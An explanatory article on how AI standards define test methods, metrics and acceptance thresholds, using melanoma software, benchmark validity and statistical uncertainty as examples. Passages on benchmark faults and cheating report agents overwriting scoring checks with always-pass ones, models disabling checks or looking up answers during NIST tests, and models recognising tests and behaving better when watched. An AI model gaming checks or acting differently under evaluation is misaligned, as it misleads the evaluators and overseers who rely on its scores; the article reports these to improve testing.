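# Test Methods and Performance Thresholds in AI Standards

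## The parts of an AI test standard

A technical standard is a document that sets rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Standards specify, for example, the size of a sheet of paper or the impact a motorcycle helmet must withstand. The entry *standard* (2013) in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), restricts the term to documents that their makers agreed on by consensus and a recognised body approved.

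Committees are now writing standards for artificial intelligence. A standard needs two technical parts before anyone can check an AI system against it, a test method and an acceptance threshold. A test method is a written, repeatable procedure that produces a result about a system. It specifies what the tester examines, on which inputs and under which conditions, and how to score the output. An acceptance threshold is the value the result must reach for the system to pass. For software that examines photographs of moles for melanoma, a form of skin cancer, the test method would specify the patients, the camera and how to establish who has cancer, usually by biopsy. The threshold might be finding nine out of every ten melanomas.

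### Who writes the standards, and when they bind

Compliance with a standard is voluntary, according to the World Trade Organization agreement quoted by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2022). The agreement calls a document that people must follow a "technical regulation".

International AI standards come mainly from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a subcommittee that the IEC runs with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It writes horizontal standards, which are meant for AI systems of every kind. Sectoral standards cover a single field, such as medical devices or vehicles. Countries take part through national bodies, and the private-sector committee INCITS/AI represents the United States. Europe has its own committee, JTC 21, which the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021.

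The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, contributes research and text to AI standards, but the standards committees make the decisions. Since 2025 NIST has tried to speed up their work with "zero drafts", proposals that it writes after public comment and then submits to them. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) is an outline of one such proposal. It states that after submission the agency will have no more influence than a typical contributor. It also rules out technical detail, on the ground that the field is moving too fast, and promises a general framework for choosing tests. At the end of July 2026 NIST still listed the testing document as an outline, although a companion draft on documentation had reached full text.

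A voluntary standard can still acquire legal weight, and the European Union has the most developed process for this. Its AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy" but specifies no metric or number. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that EU product law normally works this way, with legislation stating the required result and standards supplying the technical means. The European Commission requests a standard from CEN and CENELEC, sends observers to the drafting meetings, and checks whether the finished standard reflects the law. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

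From then on, the standard gives a presumption of conformity, meaning that a company that follows it is treated as having met the corresponding legal requirement unless an authority proves otherwise. A company may also demonstrate compliance some other way. Even if it follows the standard, it remains responsible for meeting the law itself. In January 2026 the relevant European standard for accuracy was still being drafted, so the presumption was still some way off for that requirement.

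Somebody also has to establish that a product meets the requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, lists laboratory testing and certification as forms of conformity assessment. Under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems may assess themselves if they keep extensive technical documentation. Certain systems need an outside assessor, known as a notified body. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that melanoma software would probably be one of these, because EU medical-device law already requires a third-party check.

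Standards differ in what they describe. A product standard describes the properties a product must have, and a test-method standard describes how to check for them. On the testing side, ISO (2025) publishes TS 42119-2, which adapts an older series of software-testing standards to AI and has testers choose techniques according to the system's risks. A management-system standard describes an organisation's policies, responsibilities and reviews. The best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate under it is not evidence of how well a company's software performs, such as how many melanomas it misses. The European Commission also judged that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management the AI Act requires, and asked for a new standard.

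### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

Engineers use these four words loosely, often as synonyms, and the NIST outline tries to separate them. It takes the terms verification and validation from ISO 9000, the quality-management vocabulary, and bases its account of testing on the ISO 17000 family, which covers conformity assessment.

| Term | Meaning in the NIST outline | Example with a melanoma tool |
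|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Determining whether, or how far, something meets documented criteria, by a documented method. The umbrella term. | A hospital compares several products before buying one |
| Verification | Evaluation against the specification that the developers were building to | The developer confirms that the tool accepts images from every camera on the client's list |
| Validation | Evaluation against the needs of an intended use | The hospital checks that the tool works for its own patients and staff |
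| Testing | One way of evaluating: measuring a defined characteristic by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure | A laboratory runs the tool on 10,000 photographs with known diagnoses and counts the errors |

Verification and validation have different goals, and testing can serve either. A tool can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose the specification calls for photographs taken through a dermoscope, a magnifying lens that clips onto a phone, and the tool handles those perfectly. It may still be useless in a clinic where nurses photograph moles with a bare phone, and rereading the specification would not reveal this. Validation requires knowledge of the user, which the developer often lacks.

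Much evaluation involves no testing. A hospital can interview its dermatologists, or survey patients about their satisfaction without breaking satisfaction down into anything a machine could score. NIST accepts that some objectives will never become testable criteria, and says that evaluation may never fully address heavily debated questions of ethical behaviour. Its vocabulary isn't final, and *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a separate NIST draft from August, invited comments on the definitions of these same four terms.

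Machine-learning engineers use "test data" or "test set" to mean examples kept out of training. A test method in a standard usually includes such a set, along with everything else needed to repeat the measurement.

### What a test reports

A metric is the quantity that a test reports. Many metrics exist for a tool that sorts people into two groups, and the same results can look very different depending on which one is used.

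Suppose that 10,000 people go through melanoma screening and 100 of them have the disease. The tool has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the people who have melanoma. Its specificity is 95%, meaning that it clears 95% of the people who don't. Sensitivity applies to the 100 and gives 90 correct alarms and 10 missed cancers. Specificity applies to the other 9,900 and gives 9,405 people correctly cleared, which leaves 495 false alarms. Statisticians lay the four numbers out in a grid called a confusion matrix:

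| | Tool flags melanoma | Tool reports no melanoma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has melanoma | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Has no melanoma | 495 (false positives) | 9,405 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Other metrics follow from the same four cells. Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct:

(90 + 9,405) / 10,000 = 94.95%

Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that turn out to be right:

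90 / (90 + 495) = 15.4%

Negative predictive value is the share of all-clears that turn out to be right:

9,405 / (9,405 + 10) = 99.9%

A patient flagged by this 95%-accurate tool therefore has about a 15% chance of having melanoma. Healthy people outnumber sick people 99 to 1, so even a small error rate produces more false alarms than there are cancers to find. The accuracy figure doesn't reveal this. Worse, a program can score higher than the real tool without ever finding a melanoma. If it labels everybody healthy without looking at the photographs, it is right 9,900 times out of 10,000, which gives it an accuracy of 99%, four points above the real tool's.

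The British company Skin Analytics sells DERM, a system that assesses skin lesions from photographs. In *DERM makes medical history as world's first autonomous skin cancer detection system*, the company announced European approval and "a 99.8% accuracy rate in ruling out cancer", against 98.9% for dermatologists. The Associated Press repeated the figure in its headline, *AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate* (2025). Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues open their paper with the figure and object that a program that never detected melanoma could score about as well in the general population.

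The 99.8% isn't accuracy in the statistical sense, though. Both percentages match NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), an evaluation that Edge Health carried out for the English health service, and there they are negative predictive values. The evaluation covered 33,693 lesions from ten hospital pathways. DERM flagged 776 melanomas correctly and failed to label 59 as melanoma; it raised 5,973 false alarms and correctly classed 26,885 lesions as something else. Those counts allow a comparison with the worked example:

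| Metric | Worked example | DERM in the NHS data | "Healthy" for everybody, in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 92.9% | 0% |
| Specificity | 95% | 81.8% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 94.95% | 82.1% | 99% |
| Precision | 15.4% | 11.5% | undefined, as it flags nobody |
| Negative predictive value | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% |

Negative predictive value is a reasonable choice here because the health service wants to use DERM to discharge people with harmless moles, so it needs to know how often an all-clear is wrong. But the evaluation measured how well DERM excluded melanoma, while the press release makes the broader claim that it rules out "cancer".

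Negative predictive value also depends on the share of people who are ill. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, followed DERM's first three months in a hospital department in North West England and found a negative predictive value of 85%. They counted all skin cancers and included only lesions that had been biopsied. Their published rates imply that roughly two in five of these were cancerous. In the NHS data, 2.5% of lesions were melanomas. The two figures are compatible because they describe different groups of lesions and different diseases. If a test method didn't specify both the group and the disease, a seller could choose the more flattering figure.

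### Three kinds of threshold

The word "threshold" has several meanings in this field, and DERM is a convenient system for telling two of them apart.

An operating threshold is a setting inside the system that turns a score into an output. *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology* (Marsden, Morgan and colleagues, 2023) describes how DERM gives each image a set of numbers, one per type of lesion, that add up to 1. Each type has its own threshold, and DERM reports the most serious type whose number exceeds its threshold. A mole that scores 0.95 for "benign" and 0.05 for "melanoma" can therefore be reported as suspected melanoma if the melanoma threshold is below 0.05. This caution is deliberate, and according to Earnshaw and colleagues, each hospital trust can have the thresholds adjusted to suit how much risk it will accept.

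Changing the operating threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. *Clinical and technical evidence*, from NICE, the body that advises the NHS on medical technology, gives figures for a melanoma algorithm on iPhone images. Set to catch every melanoma, the algorithm had a specificity of 64.8%. Set to catch 95%, it reached 78.1% on all lesions. Among the 9,900 healthy people in the worked example, the first setting would produce about 3,485 false alarms and the second about 2,168, but the second would miss five in every hundred melanomas. The software is the same in both cases, so a test result that doesn't record the threshold is hard to interpret.

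An acceptance threshold is the value of a metric that a system must reach to pass. It is set outside the system, so changing it can change the verdict but not the diagnoses. Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Response*, give targets for DERM that were fixed in advance: a sensitivity of at least 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, and 90% for several other conditions. They report that DERM exceeded these targets in real use. Several of them work for the company that makes DERM, but the NHS evaluation lets readers check the melanoma target against data that someone else analysed.

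Whether DERM passes depends on how the test scores melanomas that the software flags as some other suspicious lesion. The evaluation counted these as missed, so DERM found 776 of 835 melanomas, or 92.9%, which is a fail. But 19 of the 59 missed melanomas had been flagged this way and sent to a dermatologist. If those 19 count as found, since the patients do get seen, the total is 795 of 835, or 95.2%, which is a pass.

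DERM's measured sensitivity of 95.2% is only 0.2 points above the target. With 835 melanomas, chance alone could account for that margin, and the true sensitivity may well be below 95%. A decision rule sets in advance how to account for such measurement uncertainty when comparing a result with a threshold. One rule might accept any measured value of 95% or more. A stricter one might require the whole range of plausible values to lie above 95%, and DERM's result would fail it.

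The choice of metric can also change whether a system passes. In a study of 572 patients by Marsden and colleagues, several of them also company employees, DERM's target was an AUROC above 0.9 for each of two common skin cancers. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen lesion of another type, and it doesn't depend on an operating threshold. DERM missed both targets on the reference camera. With operating thresholds applied, its sensitivity on the same images was 98% and 94%, which meets the targets that Thomas and colleagues cite, but its specificity was only 38% and 28%.

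A high threshold can still be easy to meet. The NHS evaluation suggests a negative predictive value of 99% as a sensible safety target for tools like DERM. In the worked example, the program that labels everybody healthy scores exactly 99% and would pass. Among the NHS patients, where melanoma was two and a half times as common, the same program would score 97.5% and fail. The target is only useful with a stated population and, preferably, a minimum sensitivity.

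The remaining kind, the capability threshold, applies to the most powerful general-purpose AI models. It is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help somebody build a biological weapon, at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. Unlike melanoma software, which has to reach its acceptance threshold to get onto the market, a model that reaches a capability threshold may have to stay off the market until the safeguards are ready.

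## Whether a test measures what it claims to measure

Melanoma software is relatively easy to test, because a biopsy shows who has cancer. Many of the properties that people want from AI systems, such as a chatbot's safety or ability to reason, have no equivalent check. Social scientists call such a property a construct, meaning that a tester can't observe it directly and has to infer it from things that are observable. Intelligence is the classic example. The tester measures a countable stand-in, such as the number of correct answers to fifty questions. The stand-in may be a poor one, but the test will still produce a number that somebody can compare with a threshold.

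### Kinds of validity

Psychologists and exam boards faced this problem long before AI engineers did. According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, theorists up to about 1950 treated validity as a fixed property of a test, which they could express as a statistic by checking whether its scores agreed with other measures. Theorists now generally ask whether people interpret and use the scores appropriately.

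Messick set out this newer view in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* in 1995. He argued that validity is a property of how people interpret and act on a score, not of the test itself. A school maths test can be good evidence that a child can divide fractions but poor evidence that she would make a good engineer.

Messick, who worked at the Educational Testing Service, described two ways a test can go wrong. It can leave out important parts of what it is meant to measure, or it can pick up unrelated things that may lower or raise scores. Long sentences in a maths exam can lower the score of a child who reads badly, and a reading exam can be too easy for a child who already knows the passage. Tests of language models have both kinds of scoring error. A strict answer format can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, and a model may score higher because the questions were in its training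 data.

Most discussions of AI tests use four terms, which the table applies to a test of whether a chatbot reasons well:

| Term | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | The degree to which the test measures the property that its makers claim it measures | The chatbot scores well because it remembers the answers |
| Content validity | The degree to which the tasks cover all the important parts of the property | Every question is about arithmetic |
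| Internal validity | The degree to which the result is true in the test's own setting, and doesn't come from a fault in the set-up | A bug marks blank answers as correct |
| External validity | The degree to which the result holds under the conditions of real use | Real users ask vaguer questions, and the chatbot does much worse |

The boundaries between the terms vary by discipline. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) counts content validity as one of seven aspects of construct validity. It also treats validity as a matter of degree rather than as simply present or absent.

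Jacobs and Wallach give an example from American health care, where some programmes use software to select patients with complex illnesses for extra help. The programmes are meant for the people who would benefit most. The software's designers assumed that these are the people with the greatest needs, and many measured need by the predicted cost of a patient's care. But cost also depends on access, and a very ill person who rarely gets to see a doctor costs little. Jacobs and Wallach cite research by Obermeyer and colleagues, who found that only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy. Checking the predictions against the following year's bills wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the model could have predicted the bills perfectly and still misjudged need.

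Other evidence can help a tester find such mismatches. Scores should agree with those from established tests of the same construct (convergent validity) and shouldn't track unrelated constructs (discriminant validity). They should also help predict related facts that the test didn't use (predictive validity). But tests can also agree because they share an error. COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. As Jacobs and Wallach point out, its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that rely on arrests. These programs would all mismeasure reoffending in the same way, because the police arrest some innocent people and some crimes lead to no arrest.

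### From a property to a claim

A test maker names the property to be measured, writes an operational definition of what counts as having it, chooses tasks, decides how to score them, and states what the score means. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines these steps for GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school maths problems. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring method, which people use to compare models. GSM8K's makers offered it as a way to probe reasoning, so it shows how far a test can support the claim that a model reasons well.

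Reasoning includes proving a theorem, finding the fault in an engine and spotting a bad argument, but GSM8K's definition covers only word problems that take several steps of basic arithmetic. The benchmark's makers acknowledge that the problems require reading comprehension as well as logic, so a low score could come from poor reasoning or poor reading. Bean and colleagues suggest labelling each problem with how much of each skill it requires.

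The tasks also require calculation. GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator, but the benchmark doesn't include one, so the same model can get different scores depending on whether the tester supplies one. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model answer with an expression, such as 12 × 7 + 5, and having the scoring program calculate the result. They also suggest adding reworded versions of the questions, which exams for people rarely include, because small changes in phrasing can cause a language model to make mistakes.

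GSM8K uses exact-match scoring, which marks a final answer correct only if it equals the stored one. This takes little effort and gives consistent results, but it ignores the model's reasoning. A model gets no credit if it reasons correctly but makes an error in the last sum, and full credit if it has memorized the answer. Memorization has probably raised scores, because models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems.

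Bean and colleagues nevertheless judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school maths. The inference fails at the last step, from "solves school maths problems" to "reasons well". One remedy is to make a narrower claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) recommends first deciding whether a claim concerns a criterion (roughly, an outcome that testers can measure directly) or a construct. If the claim is only that a model can solve school maths problems, a representative sample of such problems is most of what the tester needs.

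The larger claim needs more evidence, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes what that evidence might look like. Across models, scores on different maths benchmarks should correlate with each other, and more strongly than they correlate with scores on, say, French vocabulary. If all the scores correlated equally, the maths benchmarks might be measuring something far more general than maths.

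### What reviewers found in existing benchmarks

Few benchmarks come with that much evidence. Bean and colleagues started their review with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and they used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to remove papers that didn't fit the review's criteria. Then 29 experts examined the remaining 522 and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The experts answered a set of questions about each paper they kept.

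| Finding | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the property that the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Presented evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with other benchmarks of similar properties | 35.2% |
| Compared results with human performance | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
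| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Even where a paper gave a definition, the experts considered it contested in 47.8% of cases. One of their examples is "harmlessness". This is a problem for anyone who wants to certify a chatbot as safe, because two companies could test for harmlessness using different definitions and both report a pass.

The percentages are rough. Pairs of reviewers read a sample of 46 papers and agreed moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also omits benchmarks that AI companies release without submitting them to a conference. The 53.4% measures how often researchers argued that their benchmark was valid, and a benchmark may be valid even if its paper doesn't make that argument.

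Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, looked for faults in ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to complete a task in many steps. They say a sound benchmark must have task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the scoring program reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks lacked task validity, seven lacked outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

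One of the ten was τ-bench, which simulates customer service. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The correct response is to refuse and leave the booking alone, but the scoring program only checks that the booking is unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the section, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o managed 35%. The program in the melanoma example that labelled everybody healthy did well for much the same reason.

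SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, kept its checks in a password-protected archive that the agent could overwrite without knowing the password. An agent could replace them with a check that always succeeds and score 100% without solving any tasks. Faults can also lower scores. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer, and 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section had stopped working because the websites had changed since its release. This lowered one leading agent's score by 28 percentage points.

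Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist to catch such faults and tried it on CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security holes in web applications. One type of attack makes a database pause and measures the delay. The scoring program searched the database's log for the pause command, but the command can appear there without running, so an agent could pass by writing it anywhere in a query. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated measured performance by 32.5%. Some benchmark makers now use the checklist themselves. *Automating ML for Science* (October 2026) goes through the checklist's three parts and names the lack of a comparison with human researchers as the main gap.

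### What official guidance asks of an evaluator

In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models and of agents built on them. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary, and divides them into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

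*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes a draft under which evaluators first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result. For each benchmark, they document what it actually measures and whether it captures the property directly or only through a proxy. According to the draft, automated benchmarks work best for structured, stable tasks with answers that a program can verify, and less well for tasks that are subjective or involve people.

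Evaluators should share details and data when they report results, and claim only what the benchmark supports. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) endorses this but objects that the draft concentrates on what a model can do. The Princeton researchers want NIST to give equal weight to whether the model does it every time.

A second document, *Best Practice*, came out in July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote it for outside firms that test other companies' models. The Network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Best Practice* builds on NIST AI 800-2 and still links to its January draft.

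The Network asks evaluators to define the construct precisely, state what the definition excludes, and measure its components separately. Several of these instructions repeat Bean and colleagues' recommendations almost word for word. The Network then asks evaluators to survey the available benchmarks, read some of the questions, and check that the benchmarks aren't so easy that all the leading models score near the top. The document also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, so these terms now matter to companies' lawyers too.

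The Network's document explicitly leaves out the interpretation of results, so an evaluator can follow every step in it and still not know what score is good enough.

### Leaked questions and secret tests

Language models learn from large collections of text, which often include published test questions. This is called contamination, and Bean and colleagues expect it even when developers act in good faith. A subtler version can occur even if a model has never seen the questions. If researchers spend years keeping whichever techniques raise the score on a popular benchmark, they end up with techniques that suit that benchmark, and the score no longer indicates how well a model does at anything else.

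Test makers can defend against memorisation by adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that helps developers filter the questions out of training data and helps testers detect whether a model has memorised them. They can also generate fresh questions by program, or keep some or all of the questions secret, which is called sequestering.

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes AITE, a NIST programme that uses sequestering to test models on data their developers haven't seen. Participation is voluntary, and anybody may submit a model that meets the criteria and can connect to NIST's interface. Testing was to start in summer 2026 with a limited number of models and tasks, then expand over four phases. NIST warned against reading too much into early results because the first version includes few datasets.

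Keeping a test secret makes its faults harder to find. Zhu and colleagues could find the faults in their ten benchmarks because they chose from those with published code. If τ-bench had been secret, outsiders might never have learned that an agent could pass more than a third of the airline tasks by doing nothing. In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues therefore encourage test makers to publish data and scoring code while taking precautions against contamination. A secret test needs someone else to check it for faults, such as an independent reviewer with access to the questions.

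Sequestering also helps little if a model can find the answer during the test. When NIST searched transcripts for cheating, it found that some models had looked up walkthroughs of security exercises online. Others had exploited the scoring, for instance by disabling the checks in a programming task. The Network recommends cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it, isolating the test environment, and scanning transcripts for signs of cheating.

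### Automated graders

Exact matching works for grading a sum but not an essay or a piece of medical advice. Human graders are slow and expensive, so testers increasingly use another language model to grade answers. About 17% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used a model to grade at least some answers.

A model used as a grader is a measuring instrument with errors of its own, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) examines such graders in the terms that Jacobs and Wallach use for other measurements. In WebArena, a test of how agents use websites, Zhu and colleagues found that the model grading the answers accepted an empty reply as correct when the stored answer was "N/A". Simpler graders also make mistakes. A program that only looks for the right words in a reply may pass an agent that lists every possible answer.

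The usual remedy is to have people mark a representative sample of the same answers and compare the results. The Network asks for this whenever a model does the grading, and suggests using several graders and measuring how often they agree. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil-rights organisation, describes testing language models that recommend homes to buyers. The scoring was automated, but people who read the raw data found invented facts and faulty prompts that the scoring had missed. NFHA also warns that the company behind a grading model may withdraw it, which breaks the test. This is a serious problem for a standard, because it has to give comparable results for years.

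According to the Network, automation may also gradually lead evaluators to test properties that a machine can score easily instead of those they care about. For example, a program can count how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests much more easily than judge whether the chatbot gave a frightened person good advice.

### Weak elicitation and unrepresentative questions

Some tests understate what a model can do. The model may misread an ambiguous instruction, refuse a harmless request, or need more time to reason than the tester allows. Elicitation means adjusting prompts and settings until the result reflects the model's abilities. It is especially important in tests for dangerous abilities, where a badly prompted model can look harmless.

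Elicitation can also go too far. A tester who keeps changing the prompt until the score rises may end up with a prompt that suits only those questions. The Network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets: two to five questions for initial experiments, 70–80% of the total for tuning the prompt, and the remaining 20–30% for the final result. With 200 questions, a tester might use 4 for experiments, 150 for tuning and 46 for the result. She must not look at those 46 while tuning. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb. Their drawback is that a result from 46 questions is much less certain than one from 200.

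Testers also have to decide whether to give every model the same prompt. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, so identical prompts aren't necessarily fair. The Network says that scoring should always be the same, but that prompts should depend on the test's purpose. Testers who want to know the most each model can do should tune the prompts for each one separately. Either way, they should record the settings, including whether the model's safeguards were on and which company was running it, since the same model can perform differently between providers.

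Even when a test draws out a model's best performance, the result is misleading if the questions are unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Because pupils sit it without calculators, its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can solve problems with awkward numbers. At least 27% of the benchmarks in the review relied to some extent on convenience sampling (using whatever questions are at hand). Bean and colleagues prefer to define the whole range of tasks first and then sample from it at random, either overall or within each important subgroup. For melanoma software, the subgroups might be skin tones and types of camera.

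### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently when something in its input, such as an artificial scenario or an unusually tidy question, suggests that it is being tested. The Network treats this as a threat to external validity, because real users rarely supply such clues. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the model may behave better than usual on all of them.

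Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while the test ran. The company's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

Some models write in their reasoning that the situation looks like a test. Evaluators can search transcripts for such remarks, by hand or with another model, and the Network asks them to report what they find and discuss how it affects the result. But a model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised one. In July 2026 the Network described measuring this unspoken recognition as an open line of research. Until they can measure it, evaluators can make their tests look more like ordinary use and treat good behaviour in an obviously artificial test as weak evidence.

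### Effects on people

Critics of benchmarks complain more broadly that a laboratory can measure a system's answers but not how those answers affect people. NFHA's letter, which 17 other organisations signed, applies this complaint to housing. American estate agents have a history of steering, or directing buyers towards particular neighbourhoods according to race. A language model that recommends homes could do the same while giving fluent and factually correct answers. The letter argues that existing benchmarks weren't designed to detect steering, and that an evaluator can follow NIST's draft carefully and still miss it if she never defines discrimination as something to measure.

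This objection is partly about content validity, and better laboratory tests could address that part. NFHA asks for some, such as sending a model identical requests that differ only in the buyer's race and comparing the replies. But it also wants human review, field tests and monitoring after release, since some harms only appear when people act on what the system tells them. The letter gives no figures from NFHA's own housing tests, so readers can't tell from it how common steering by language models is.

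NIST had begun a partial reply in May 2024, when it launched ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). The report on its pilot, NIST (2025), describes tests of chatbots in three everyday tasks. One chatbot had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, another planned meals around dietary restrictions, and a third planned trips. NIST tested each in three ways. Model testing used a fixed script of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the chatbot break its rules. In field testing, people used it as they would at home and then filled in a questionnaire. Seven annotators assessed 508 conversations in all.

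NIST combined the annotators' judgements with the testers' own opinions in a score from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. It published three examples:

| | Trip planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The columns describe different applications and tasks, so only comparisons within a column make sense. The TV guide did best on the scripted prompts and worst with ordinary users, as the critics would expect. The meal planner did worst on the script, which included requests on behalf of people with nut allergies and coeliac disease. Ordinary users may not have raised such cases. Field testing therefore adds information, but it can't replace a script that deliberately covers rare and dangerous situations. In each example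 the overall score equals the worst of the three, so a good result in one kind of test can't offset a bad result in another.

ARIA also has validity problems. The television task is a stand-in for protecting private or dangerous information, but a chatbot that withholds the ending of a series may still reveal somebody's medical records. NIST matched its questions to the property it wanted to measure only after testing, although it says it may do this at the design stage in future. Human judgement wasn't a reliable reference either. When annotators in the initial round considered whether a chatbot had broken its rules, they answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times.

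The pilot also captured only what people thought immediately after a conversation. The questionnaire asked users of the meal planner how likely they were to cook the recommended meal. NIST would have to follow up with users after they ate the meal to learn whether it made anyone ill.

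## How certain a result is, and how that enters the verdict

The result of even a valid test depends partly on luck. A tester may happen to choose questions that a chatbot answers unusually well, and many AI systems answer the same question differently from one run to the next. A standard therefore has to specify how precise a result must be and how to treat a system that scores close to the threshold.

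Statisticians describe the role of luck with a standard error. This is roughly the typical distance between a test result and the score that an endless supply of similar questions would give. For a test scored right or wrong, it depends on the share of correct answers, p, and the number of questions, n:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a chatbot answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, its score of 90% has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 88.1% to 91.9%. If many testers each drew their own 1,000 questions and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. The earlier example of prompt tuning left only 46 questions for the final result. With that many, the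 interval around a score of 90% would run from about 81% to 99%.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) asked evaluators to report the standard error and the number of questions with every score. He gives an invented example in which one model beats another by 3.1 points on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.0 to 7.2 points, which includes zero, so the lead could be due to chance. Bean and colleagues' review found that few evaluators did such calculations at the time. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, most of the literature still reports scores without error bars, although one model's score can vary between two runs by more than the published gap between two models.

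### Related questions and repeated runs

The formula assumes that questions are independent, but often they aren't. MGSM, a maths test, has 250 problems that each appear in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in German will often fail it in French too. Miller therefore adds a term for every pair of questions from the same group. The term is positive if both scores fall on the same side of the average, so the standard error grows when a model tends to get the questions in a group right or wrong together. For models made by Anthropic, where Miller works, this raised the standard error on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which means the 2,500 questions gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the standard error tripled.

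Repeated runs raise a different problem. Suppose that two chatbots each score 900 out of 1,000. The first always gets the same 900 questions right and the same 100 wrong. The second has a 90% chance on every question, so it fails a different hundred or so each time. A single run can't tell them apart. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) splits the variance of a score, which is the square of its standard error, into two parts:

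variance = (variance between questions / n) + (variance within questions / (n × k))

Here k is the number of times the tester asks each question. The first chatbot has no variance within questions, so repeating them doesn't reduce its standard error, but adding new questions would. The second has no variance between questions, so asking each one four times halves its standard error, just as adding 3,000 new questions would.

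Real models fall in between. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice then cuts the variance by a third, and asking it four times cuts the variance by half, but no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two thirds.

Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature to make its results less random, unless people will use the model at that temperature. Temperature controls how often the model picks something other than its most likely answer. At a temperature of zero, a true-or-false question that the model usually gets right 60% of the time is answered correctly every time, and one it usually gets right 40% of the time is always answered wrong. This moves the randomness into the differences between questions, where repeating each question can't reduce it.

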